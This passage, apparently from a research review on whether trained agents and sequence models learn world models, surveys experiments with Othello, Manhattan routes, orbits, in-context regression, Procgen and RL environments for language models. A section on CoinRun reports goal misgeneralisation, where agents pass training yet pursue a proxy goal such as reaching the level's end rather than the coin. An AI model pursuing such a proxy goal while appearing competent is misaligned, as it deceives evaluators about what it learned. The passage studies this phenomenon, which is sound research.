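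A single goal can be enough to determine the transitions of a deterministic environment, because we only have to find the one next state whose value matches. This fails if two states have the same value, as in a maze where two squares are each three steps from the exit. Adding a small random number to the reward for each state removes such ties. In stochastic environments, one goal is generally not enough. Letcher and colleagues construct environments in which no single reward function determines the transitions, even given the values for every policy and every discount factor.

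If each action can lead to at most N states and we know which ones, N − 1 goals are enough for almost all reward functions, however large the environment. If we don't know which ones, 2N − 1 are enough.

### A grid, a robot arm and a car

Letcher and colleagues first tested P-learning in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open squares in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. In the windy version, a move goes in the chosen direction half the time and sideways otherwise. In the teleporting version, four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room. The researchers tested each extracted model by using it to plan for two goals that the agent had not trained on.

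| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Goals sufficient in theory | Result on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance | 1 | 1 | optimal |
| Windy | 4 | 4 | within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | 20 | 68 | within about 0.1% of optimal |

Extraction was made easier in the first two versions. In the version without chance, the procedure assumed that every action has a single result, and the rewards included the random numbers that prevent ties. In the windy version, the procedure considered only the agent's own square and the four next to it. The teleporting version had no such help, yet extraction there needed far fewer goals than the theory requires. One likely reason is that most moves there still have a guaranteed result, which few sets of non-negative probabilities can imitate.

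Reacher is a simulated robot arm with two joints. Each of the four training goals required the fingertip to come within 0.2 units of a different point one unit from the base. The theory would require a continuous range of goals, covering joint speeds as well as positions. The agent's value estimates were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Plans made with this model were close to optimal for reaching a point twice as far out as any training goal, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds, although no training reward depended directly on speed.

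Inaccurate values can still give a good model, plausibly because training pushes them to agree with each other across real transitions, even when they are too high or too low overall. In the lift example, if the robot overestimates the values of every floor and the lift by 20%, the equations still give the same probabilities.

The figure of 0.00012 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the extraction starts from a model that predicts almost no change between steps, which is probably already a decent guess when the steps are short. The planning results are better evidence, because a model that predicted no change would be useless for reaching a target speed.

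In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four positions and another on four speeds. The model extracted from the first agent had an error of 0.0067, and plans made with it did well on new goals, such as climbing the hill without exceeding a speed limit. The two agents' models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the two models also share their mistakes, which may come from the extraction method or the training set-up, since both were nearly the same for the two agents.

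Letcher and colleagues also trained ten Reacher agents at each of 42 network sizes. The networks that earned higher returns gave more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between performance and accuracy and an ordinary correlation of 0.82. This is evidence that the accuracy doesn't come only from the extraction method, since the same method did worse on weaker agents. However, all the agents faced the same four goals in the same environment, and a larger network can represent values more precisely, which should improve both the agent's decisions and any model calculated from its values. We therefore can't conclude from the correlation that better performance generally requires a better model.

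### World models trained on expert behaviour

The favourable results all come from agents with broad experience. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested world models trained on narrower data, recorded from a policy that pursued one goal competently. These models predict what follows an observation and an action, but they are not agents, so a separate planner searches for actions that should lead to the goal.

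Suppose the expert in the recordings always turns left when it leaves the lift. A model can predict every recording perfectly by learning that a robot leaving the lift ends up in the left-hand corridor, whatever action it takes. The model will then give the planner the wrong prediction for turning right. Nam and colleagues prove that if actions make any difference, a model that ignores them cannot be correct across all combinations of familiar states and actions.

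The experiment used eight new tasks built from four existing ones. In one original task, for example, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and in one of the new tasks it has to reach a corner without touching the block. Statistical checks confirmed that the positions, angles and actions in the new tasks were individually familiar from training, so the tasks were new in how they combined these features. Density ratios become large in this situation even though no single feature is unusual.

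Nam and colleagues tested five models that learn from images and three that receive the true state. The state-based models planned as well as before, or better, on the four tasks that only involve moving through free space. They planned worse on the four that involve handling objects, where prediction errors were often ten to a thousand times larger than on the original tasks. The image-based models deteriorated more. In a simple navigation task, their predictions improved on the new routes but their planning got worse, even though every position looked familiar.

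The researchers also changed the action given to each model while keeping the state fixed. The predictions changed less in regions where the expert's goal strongly limited what it did. This fits the idea that the models had partly learned to predict the expert's behavior instead of the effects of actions, although predictions that change less are not necessarily wrong.

### What the goals and the data contributed

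Goal variety mattered in the experiments of Letcher and colleagues. FourRooms agents trained for ten million steps regardless of the number of goals, and in the windy version four goals were enough to recover the transition function but one was not. Extra goals add equations, which narrow down the transition functions that fit the values.

But the equations give the right answer only if the values reflect what the actions do, which the agent has to learn from experience. Letcher and colleagues' agents began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to 10% by the middle of training and stayed there. In FourRooms, this meant about 3.25 million random actions, or about 12,000 for each of the 272 combinations of square and action. In Reacher, the arm also started from random angles and speeds. The extracted model was less accurate in MountainCar, where every episode began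 with the car at rest near the bottom of the valley. We would expect this if coverage matters, but Reacher and MountainCar differ in many other ways.

The agents may also have trained on more goals than the headline numbers show, because they used hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at a different goal. In its usual form, a robot that aims for the kitchen and ends up in the hall also learns from the episode as if the hall had been its goal.

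The evidence fits the idea that broad data teach the agent how the environment works, and a variety of goals makes that knowledge recoverable from its values. The 20-state experiment supports the role of data most clearly, since its agents acquired accurate models without any goals in training. *AnyGoal* also supports this idea, but its tasks involve images, physical contact and different learning methods, so it isn't a controlled comparison. A direct test would train agents on identical goals, some with random exploration and some with only expert recordings, and then apply P-learning to both. Neither set of extraction experiments makes this comparison.

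These results are consistent with the goal theorem, but they undermine the inference that training on many goals will produce a world model regardless of the data.

### What might carry over to larger environments

Random exploration is practical in an environment with 68 squares, but it fails when important states can be reached only through long sequences of correct actions. If reaching a state takes 20 particular actions in a row, with five choices at each step, a random policy succeeds about once in 95 trillion attempts. An agent in a large environment must therefore explore selectively, and its value estimates for actions it has rarely tried may be badly wrong.

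The number of goals may be less of an obstacle in large environments, because the N − 1 result depends only on how many outcomes each action can have, not on the total number of states. A robot that can move only to neighbouring squares needs no more goals in a warehouse than in a single room, if its values are accurate and we know which squares are neighbours. Small errors in the values can matter, especially when the goals are so similar that their equations are nearly redundant. Letcher and colleagues have not tested P-learning in very large finite environments, and their theory excludes agents that see only part of the state.

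Nam and colleagues describe a similar way that limited data could be enough. If the next value of each variable depends on only a few others, the data need to cover only the combinations of those few. For instance, a robot's position after a step may depend only on its previous position and its action, so it can learn to walk in one part of a building and use what it learned elsewhere. Contact makes this harder, because the effect of pushing a block depends on the positions and angles of both the robot and the block, and on whether they are touching.

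## Experiments that vary the data given to sequence models

A sequence model learns to predict the next token in a sequence, such as a word, a move in a game or a turn on a route. Because the model learns from recordings, researchers can change how varied the recordings are and test what it learns. Some experiments compare training on expert recordings with training on random ones, and others compare training on a few tasks with training on many. Nam and colleagues found that world models trained only on expert recordings often perform poorly on new combinations of familiar states and actions.

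### Othello games played at random and by experts

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to predict moves in Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip any opposing discs trapped between two of their own. Each token names one of 60 squares, and the input includes neither the board nor the rules. They trained one model on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

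On games it had not seen, the expert-trained model's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the model trained on random games and 93.29% for an untrained one. Probes, which are classifiers trained on a network's internal activations, predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 9.4% of squares wrong for the expert-trained model, 1.7% for the model trained on random games and about 25% for an untrained network.

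A probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations to change the probe's output for one square, for example from white to black. The model's predictions changed to match the edited board, averaging 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. The edits also worked on boards that can never arise in legal play (0.06 errors compared with 2.59), so this structure holds up well outside the training distribution.

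To check that the model had not simply memorised games, they trained another on 20 million random games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. The new model still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

We can't conclude from this that random play teaches more than expert play, because the random set contained almost 180 times as many games. The two datasets in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) have the same imbalance, with 132,588 championship games and 23,796,010 synthetic ones. The two models also had different things to learn, because experts choose good moves and a model that predicts their games has to learn strategy as well as the rules. When Li and colleagues mapped which squares influenced each prediction, the model trained on random games depended on the few squares that made the move legal, while the expert-trained model depended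 on many others.

### Why a legal next move is weak evidence

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed that a model can make legal predictions at a high rate without tracking the state of the game. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a model that always picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

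They also prove that if a model's set of possible next tokens is exactly right after every valid sequence, it has recovered the rules completely. This is a worst-case condition, and a model that is nearly right on average may be far from meeting it, because two states can allow the same moves for many steps before they differ.

Their two tests look for such differences. In the compression test, two different sequences lead to the same state, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states, and the model should allow some continuations after one but not the other.

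The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns. One model was trained on shortest paths, one on shortest paths after the street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and one on random walks. All three models predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations in over 90% of cases. The model trained on shortest paths also found the true shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs.

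The researchers then introduced detours, replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one at a given rate, and did the same with moves in the two Othello models from 2022:

| Training data | Sequences | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction recall (1 is perfect) | Valid with no detours | Valid with 10% detours | Valid with 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
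| Manhattan, noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.1 million | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 20 million | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

A single detour seems to have been enough to make the model trained on shortest paths fail. When 1% of its turns became detours, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so around a third of the test routes would have included a detour, close to the 31% that failed.

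The amount of data is again a confound, but a less serious one here. The noisy-shortest-path model was no more robust than the shortest-path model, despite having ten times as much data and about 17 times as many parameters. Efficient routes never include wasted turns, so neither model had to learn to track its position after one, whereas random walks include many. Still, the experiment used three times as many random walks as noisy paths and did not compare equal amounts.

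Even the random-walk model did not recover the map. It passed the compression test for only half the states, although the test is strict, since a state fails if the model rejects even one of 30 sampled continuations. A street map reconstructed from its routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. A map reconstructed from true routes with random mistakes added at the same rate was much more accurate, so occasional random mistakes do not fully explain the model's errors. Replacing half the turns with the legal turn the model ranked least likely left 93% of its routes valid, but replacing three quarters left only 51%.

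Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in large language models. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle they gave it but scored only 0.21 on compression, which means it usually judged at least one continuation differently after two equivalent sets of clues. Because nobody varied the training data of this 2023 model, the result doesn't show what better data would have changed.

### Testing the model on a new task

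The compression and distinction tests examine a model on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether a model relies on the underlying state when it learns a new task. Ordinary probes can't determine this, partly because their results depend on how the state is described. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), describing the Othello board relative to the player whose turn it was changed the results.

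The 2025 method, called an inductive bias probe, gives every state a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tunes the model (trains it briefly) on 100 labelled examples. If the model relies on states, it should give the same label to any two sequences that lead to the same state. The probe repeats this test with 100 different sets of labels.

A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time. On the probe, it scored 0.703 for treating equal boards alike, no better than the 0.708 of a network with no previous training. It did worse than that network at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.624 compared with 0.843.

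This seems to contradict the near-perfect scores for random Othello games in 2024, but both results can be true. The transformer was more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves, so it could predict legal moves well while ignoring other facts about the board. It was trained only to predict the next move, which put little pressure on it to represent those facts.

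The training still helped with new tasks. After further training to identify which player had more discs on the board, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. So the 2025 result weakens the claim that the model organises what it has learned around the full board, without weakening the claim that it has learned a good deal about the board.

### Ten million solar systems

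The same paper includes a more striking failure. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict planets' positions, using 20 billion tokens from ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect in solar systems it had not seen (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). Over one time step, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planets stayed still.

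The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force depend only on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

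The training set was varied in the ordinary sense, since every sequence came from a different solar system, with its own star, planets and orbits. But the task was always to predict where a planet on an undisturbed orbit would be next. Kepler could do this with ellipses decades before Newton explained them with gravity. A model that fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it needs no law of force. It would go wrong only if something disturbed the orbit, such as a passing star, and no training sequence included such a disturbance.

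Larger models did not do much better on a small version of the test. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the true force for ten of them, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor, but the prompt did not say that the missing numbers were forces, and the models were not fine-tuned for the task. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

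Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the original transformer failed because of its design. Its inputs divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly. The best linear fit from its representations of the bins to the coordinates had an R² of 0.86, which is too imprecise to calculate distances, let alone forces.

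In smaller experiments on sine waves, the shortfall in this R² grew in proportion to the number of bins to the power 1.33 and shrank in proportion to the amount of data to the power 1.15. Ten times as many bins would therefore require about 14 times as much data to keep the shortfall the same. With 7,000 bins, the gains slowed as the data grew, so generating more orbits would probably not have solved the problem.

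Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. The resulting model fitted ellipses well, but to get one that used forces, they also had to limit how many past positions it received. A model given a long history continued the curve, while one given only the last two positions learned a Newtonian rule.

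This shows that ordinary transformers can learn the law, but the success came from restricting the model, not from more varied data. The restriction also suits a simplified case, because every star has the same mass in the orbits that Liu and colleagues built for their tests. The masses varied in the original data, where two positions would not be enough to predict the third because they don't determine how strongly the star pulls.

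### How many tasks a general solution needs

In the Othello and Manhattan experiments, the most varied data were also the most plentiful. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, separated variety from quantity by changing the number of distinct tasks while keeping the number of training sequences fixed. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

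Suppose every city charges a fixed taxi fare per kilometre, and a model has to predict the next fare in a city from several receipts. It has trained on cities that charge 1, 2 and 4 per kilometre, and a new city charges 2.8. The model could find the training city that the receipts most resemble. With enough receipts, this gives a rate of 2, however many more arrive. The model could instead calculate the rate from the receipts, which gives about 2.8. In the three training cities, the first method is better because it needs fewer receipts to identify the exact rate.

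In the experiment, each task had eight such rates instead of one, and each sequence contained up to 16 noisy examples. The main model was trained on 128 million sequences, and the number of tasks they came from ranged from a few to about a million. The researchers could calculate the best possible predictions both for the case where only the training tasks can occur and for the case where any task can, and compare the transformer's predictions with each.

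With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the memorising solution, performing almost perfectly on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks rose, it moved towards the general solution. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more sequences from the same tasks made the transformer more like the memorising solution. Above it, more sequences made it more like the general one, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

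That last result matters for the necessity theorems because the general solution is not the one that best satisfies the training objective. The threshold was also far lower than the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks. When the number of rates per task went from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, from about 16,000 to 33,000 to 66,000, while the number needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

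The threshold depends on the model too. A smaller transformer switched to the general solution between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can memorise more. Making the main model wider did not change its threshold. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate. If larger models need more tasks before they stop memorising, a dataset varied enough for a small model may not be varied enough for a large one.

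Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues later reproduced the pattern in regression, classification, and guessing the mix of balls in an urn (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025). At intermediate numbers of tasks, their transformers first learned the general solution and then switched to memorising as training continued, which complicates the idea of a fixed threshold. They explain this as a trade-off in which fitting the data better makes a solution more likely and being more complex makes it less likely. Memorising thousands of tasks is complex, so it takes longer to become the more likely solution.

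The time until memorisation grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, so there may be no true threshold, and models above the apparent one might also memorise with enough training. Raventós and colleagues trained their small model four times longer and found the same threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also supports a true threshold, a critical number of tasks above which a model never switches to memorising. Two estimates of that number agreed, one based on how the time to memorise diverges and the other on how well models had memorised individual tasks. But finite experiments can't rule out that models above the threshold would eventually memorise.

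Variety depends on how much of the task space the training tasks cover, as well as on how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied this coverage. Each task can be thought of as a direction in space. The training tasks were directions within a certain angle of one pole, and the test tasks were directions near the opposite pole. The models succeeded on the test tasks once the training tasks extended to about 120° from the first pole, whatever the number of dimensions. The test tasks started at 175°, so the nearest training task was still about 55° away.

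The density-ratio bound gives no guarantee for these tasks because they never occurred in training. The models succeeded anyway because the general solution is simple and happens to be correct everywhere, like the rule for pricing pizzas. We can't assume that real tasks have such a solution. Raventós and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to divide a language corpus into tasks and count them.

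### Random, expert and mixed data

Random data beat expert data in both Othello and Manhattan, partly because random moves can reach most situations in both. This isn't true of every environment. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), which trains world models on 26 Atari games, avoids purely random play because a random player never gets to the later stages of games such as Frostbite. A model trained on that play would learn nothing about those stages. The paper also avoids purely expert play, because a model trained on it typically breaks down when an agent strays slightly from the expert's path. The researchers therefore recorded an expert that took a random action some of the time. They give these arguments as reasons for their design, not as measured results.

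*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reports measurements that identify the lack of varied behaviour in expert-only data as a significant source of false predictions. Its dataset covers 200 tasks and mixes random, expert, curiosity-driven and human play. Except in the human recordings, the behaviour often switches within an episode, so an expert has to recover from a position reached through random actions. The training data for the shortest-path model in Manhattan contained no such recoveries.

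Of the three kinds of variety, expert recordings on their own were the least reliable. Random sequences produced structure that survived large departures from the training data, as long as random behaviour could reach the relevant situations. A large number of distinct tasks also produced such structure, and this result is the best controlled because the amount of data stayed the same. But training on ten million solar systems did not produce Newton's law, because the same shortcut worked in all of them. Variety helps when it includes cases that a shortcut gets wrong, or so many cases that the shortcut becomes harder to learn than the general rule.

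Applying these results to large language models remains an extrapolation, because the controlled comparisons used networks with at most 1.5 billion parameters, on games, maps and synthetic problems. To compare random and expert data more cleanly, researchers could train copies of the same network on random data, expert data and a mixture, with the same number of tokens for each, and then run the detour and compression tests on all three.

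## Experiments that vary the environments in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent produces its own data by acting, so researchers vary what it can learn by changing its environments. In procedural generation, a program builds new levels of a game. Domain randomisation keeps the task the same but randomly changes features of the simulator, such as friction or an object's weight. Developers have also begun to train language models on hundreds of separate environments. The necessity theorems depend on particular kinds of change, and a generator can produce millions of environments without making those changes.

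### How many levels an agent needs

Agents that have mastered ten levels of a video game often fail badly on the eleventh. To find out how many levels are enough, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, created CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level, gets past a series of obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the level. The researchers trained each agent for 256 million steps, then measured how many new levels from the same generator it could finish without further training:

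| Training levels | Shallow network, training levels | Shallow network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited (about 2 million) | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

With 100 training levels, both networks finished almost every level they had trained on but failed a third of new ones. The deeper network nearly closed this gap with 4,000 training levels, about one in a million of those the generator can produce. The levels all follow the same rules, so it did not need to train on every one. A maze game required far more training levels. The agent saw only the squares around it and had to remember where it had been. It solved 87% of new mazes after training on 16,000 and 99% after training on 128,000.

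Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with Procgen, a set of 16 generated games. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. These agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when the order changed, they proved to have learned almost nothing about the games in general.

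In CoinRun, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones also improved its results on new levels, more than standard remedies for overfitting such as penalising large weights did. This may be because the agent then has to recover from situations it would not have chosen, as the Manhattan models trained on random walks did.

According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), which describes a competition built on Procgen, the generator chooses the artwork and backgrounds and usually places objects at random among the valid positions. The rules of each game and the effects of the controls stay the same. Moving to a new level is therefore more like entering an unfamiliar part of one large environment than like a domain shift. Each game also has a single objective, so even unlimited levels would not meet the condition of the goal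 theorem.

These experiments show that a modest sample can be enough for good average performance on one distribution, but not that it is enough for success in every case.

### Randomised physics and generated games

Changing the physics of a simulator comes closer to the changes in the theorems. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a controller entirely in simulation and then used it to solve a Rubik's cube with a real five-fingered hand. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, generates simulated environments of increasing difficulty. The simulation need not match the real hand exactly if the controller can cope with a range of hands and cubes that includes something close enough to the real ones.

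The internal model principle also requires a controller to tolerate changes in the equipment it controls. If different versions of the physics call for different actions and the controller isn't told which version it has, it needs memory to tell them apart, as in the theorem of Yamin and colleagues. Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs that their controllers with memory had learned to adapt during use with fixed weights.

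The result doesn't show that the controllers contained the exact copy that the internal model principle predicts, because a hand can solve a cube with imperfect movements. A controller might need only a rough idea of which physics it faces, like the controller that remembers which of two heaters it has.

DeepMind's XLand varied the goals as well. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes it as a simulated 3D space that generates worlds and multiplayer games. The researchers trained populations of agents in sequence, with each generation learning from the best agent of the previous one. They judged the agents by percentiles of their normalised scores on a set of evaluation tasks.

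A low percentile is closer to a worst-case measure than an average. An agent that scores 1 on 90% of tasks and 0 on the rest averages 0.9, but its 5th percentile is 0. The researchers reported that the final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the held-out tasks, which were also impossible for humans.

XLand comes closer to the theorems' conditions than the level-count experiments do, because it varies environments and goals together. But winning a game usually requires only that the agent rank its options correctly, so broad success in XLand need not reveal exact transition probabilities.

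### The agent that went to the end of the level

In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to get the coin or to go to the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested which of the two agents learn. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

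Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. They distinguish this from a capability failure, such as getting stuck or running into a monster.

The share of coins collected is misleading here because a coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The replication suggests that this small advantage may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

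The 100,000 training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so training did not distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end. More levels of the same kind would not have helped. The causal-model theorem requires success after an intervention that moves the coin and leaves the end of the level where it was, and training never included one.

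The agents' value estimates were also wrong, but in a different way. Langosco and colleagues found, across 950 images, that these estimates were much higher near the end of the level, while the presence of a coin made no significant difference. When the researchers then made the wall at the end permeable, the estimates were highest just in front of it, yet the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases.

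This matters for methods such as P-learning, which recover a model from an agent's values. Those values can agree with the agent's actions in training but diverge from them when the environment changes, so the recovered model could poorly predict what the agent will do.

### Moving the coin in a small share of levels

Langosco and colleagues next trained agents on sets in which some levels had the coin in a random place. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and moving it in more levels reduced misgeneralisation further.

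This is better than we would expect from the average reward alone. In the replication, an agent that ignored the coin still got it in 59% of the levels where it had moved, so it missed the coin in 41% of them. If the coin moves in 2% of all levels, such an agent loses only about 0.8% of the total reward. For comparison, even the best CoinRun agents in the 2018 experiment failed about 2% of levels.

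*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this point. If scores in each level range from 0 to 1, and the wrong goal leads to bad behaviour in only a fraction α of training levels, an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly has an average regret of at most α. Training that stops at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best can therefore end with this agent when α is no greater than ε.

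As in the example of the errand across the river, the same agent can do very badly in deployment. If a fraction β of levels now separate the two goals, and the agent can lose more than C in each of those levels, its average loss can exceed βC. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, an agent could pass in training and then lose more than 0.45 per level on average.

The theorem establishes that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not which of the acceptable policies training will find. In CoinRun, training mostly found the right one at α = 0.02, but in the grid worlds that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, ordinary domain randomisation did produce goal misgeneralisation. We therefore can't treat 2% as a general threshold.

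Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could move. When they placed it at random within the rightmost 20% of each level, their agents learned to find coins anywhere, even in the middle of a level, where no training coin had been. The positions came in steps of 10%, so the agents had trained on only three. Presumably "go to the coin" was the easiest rule to learn that worked for all three.

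A similar change was much less effective in a maze game where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. One plausible reason is that going to the corner and then looking for the cheese works well whenever the cheese is near the corner. But in CoinRun, an agent that heads straight for the end will often miss a coin placed just before it.

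The kind of variety that helps depends on the shortcut:

- Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Moving the line around the maze had taught it nothing about whether colour or shape mattered.
- In another of their mazes, keys open chests and only opening a chest earns a reward. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys went on collecting every key when there were twice as many keys as chests, although half of them were now useless.
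- Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples and to pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes continued to collect shields after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

Additional data can help even without rewards. In the 2023 replication, an agent trained with a different algorithm continued to learn, without reward information, on levels where the coin had moved. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. The second company's unlabelled sleep records helped in the same way.

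### Training language models on many environments

For a language model, an "environment" is a program that sets tasks and scores the results. Some only check an answer, while others let the model use tools, such as functions that search a database or change a booking.

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments of the first kind, with tasks such as sorting lists, solving Sudokus and finding antiderivatives. They set 50 environments aside and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others, with the same training set-up each time. Every model did better on the 50 unseen environments as the number of training environments grew. Because even one environment can generate unlimited problems, they attribute the improvement to variety rather than to the amount of data.

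The range of difficulty also mattered. The method makes an environment harder once the model solves 90% of its current hardest problems. Training on a fixed range that included every difficulty level the method reached gave consistently worse results. Including a case in the distribution is therefore not enough if the model rarely gets problems at a difficulty it can learn from.

Zeng and colleagues then used all 400 environments to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original training data. Its average score on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training used more than three times as much computing and raised the average by only 0.49 points.

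Two other projects used language models to write environments. *EnvScaler* (2026) trained models to use tools over several turns, and *Envs-FORGE* (2026) trained them on software tasks. These are the gains from reinforcement learning:

| Project | Training environments | Outside tests | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 1.5B model | 400 | six reasoning benchmarks | 3.37 on average |
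| *EnvScaler*, 8B model | 191 | two tool-use benchmarks | 4.88 and 3.46 |
| *Envs-FORGE*, 35B model | 100 | two terminal benchmarks and SWE-bench Verified | 9.2, 6.4 and 3.7 |

The table doesn't show that fewer environments are better, since the models and tests all differ. The third project also compared its method with other ways of generating environments, each supplying 100. The strongest alternative was 2.4, 2.1 and 1.3 points behind, so most of the gain did not depend on the particular method.

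Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026, *Agent World Model*) generated 1,000 environments, such as online shops and travel services, with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks. They report strong results on three tool-use benchmarks that they did not use to design the environments.

Variety and quantity are hard to separate in most of this work. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments with 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The smaller synthetic set led to better results on mathematics benchmarks, but the two sets also differed in content. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) controlled for quantity by making its task mixtures more varied while keeping them the same size, and reports that skills transferred across tasks and environments.

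Training on a single domain can even make a model worse in others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained language-model agents on one domain at a time and tested them on the others. Their success rose in the training domain but often fell in the rest. A model pretrained on a large body of text may therefore lose some of its breadth if later training is narrow.

### What the new environments change

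Zeng and colleagues randomly drew their 50 unseen environments from the same 400 as the training environments, so they test average success on one distribution of environments. With only 50 environments, the basic bound leaves a margin of about 17 percentage points, although comparisons between models on the same 50 may be more precise. The outside benchmarks are a better test of transfer beyond that distribution.

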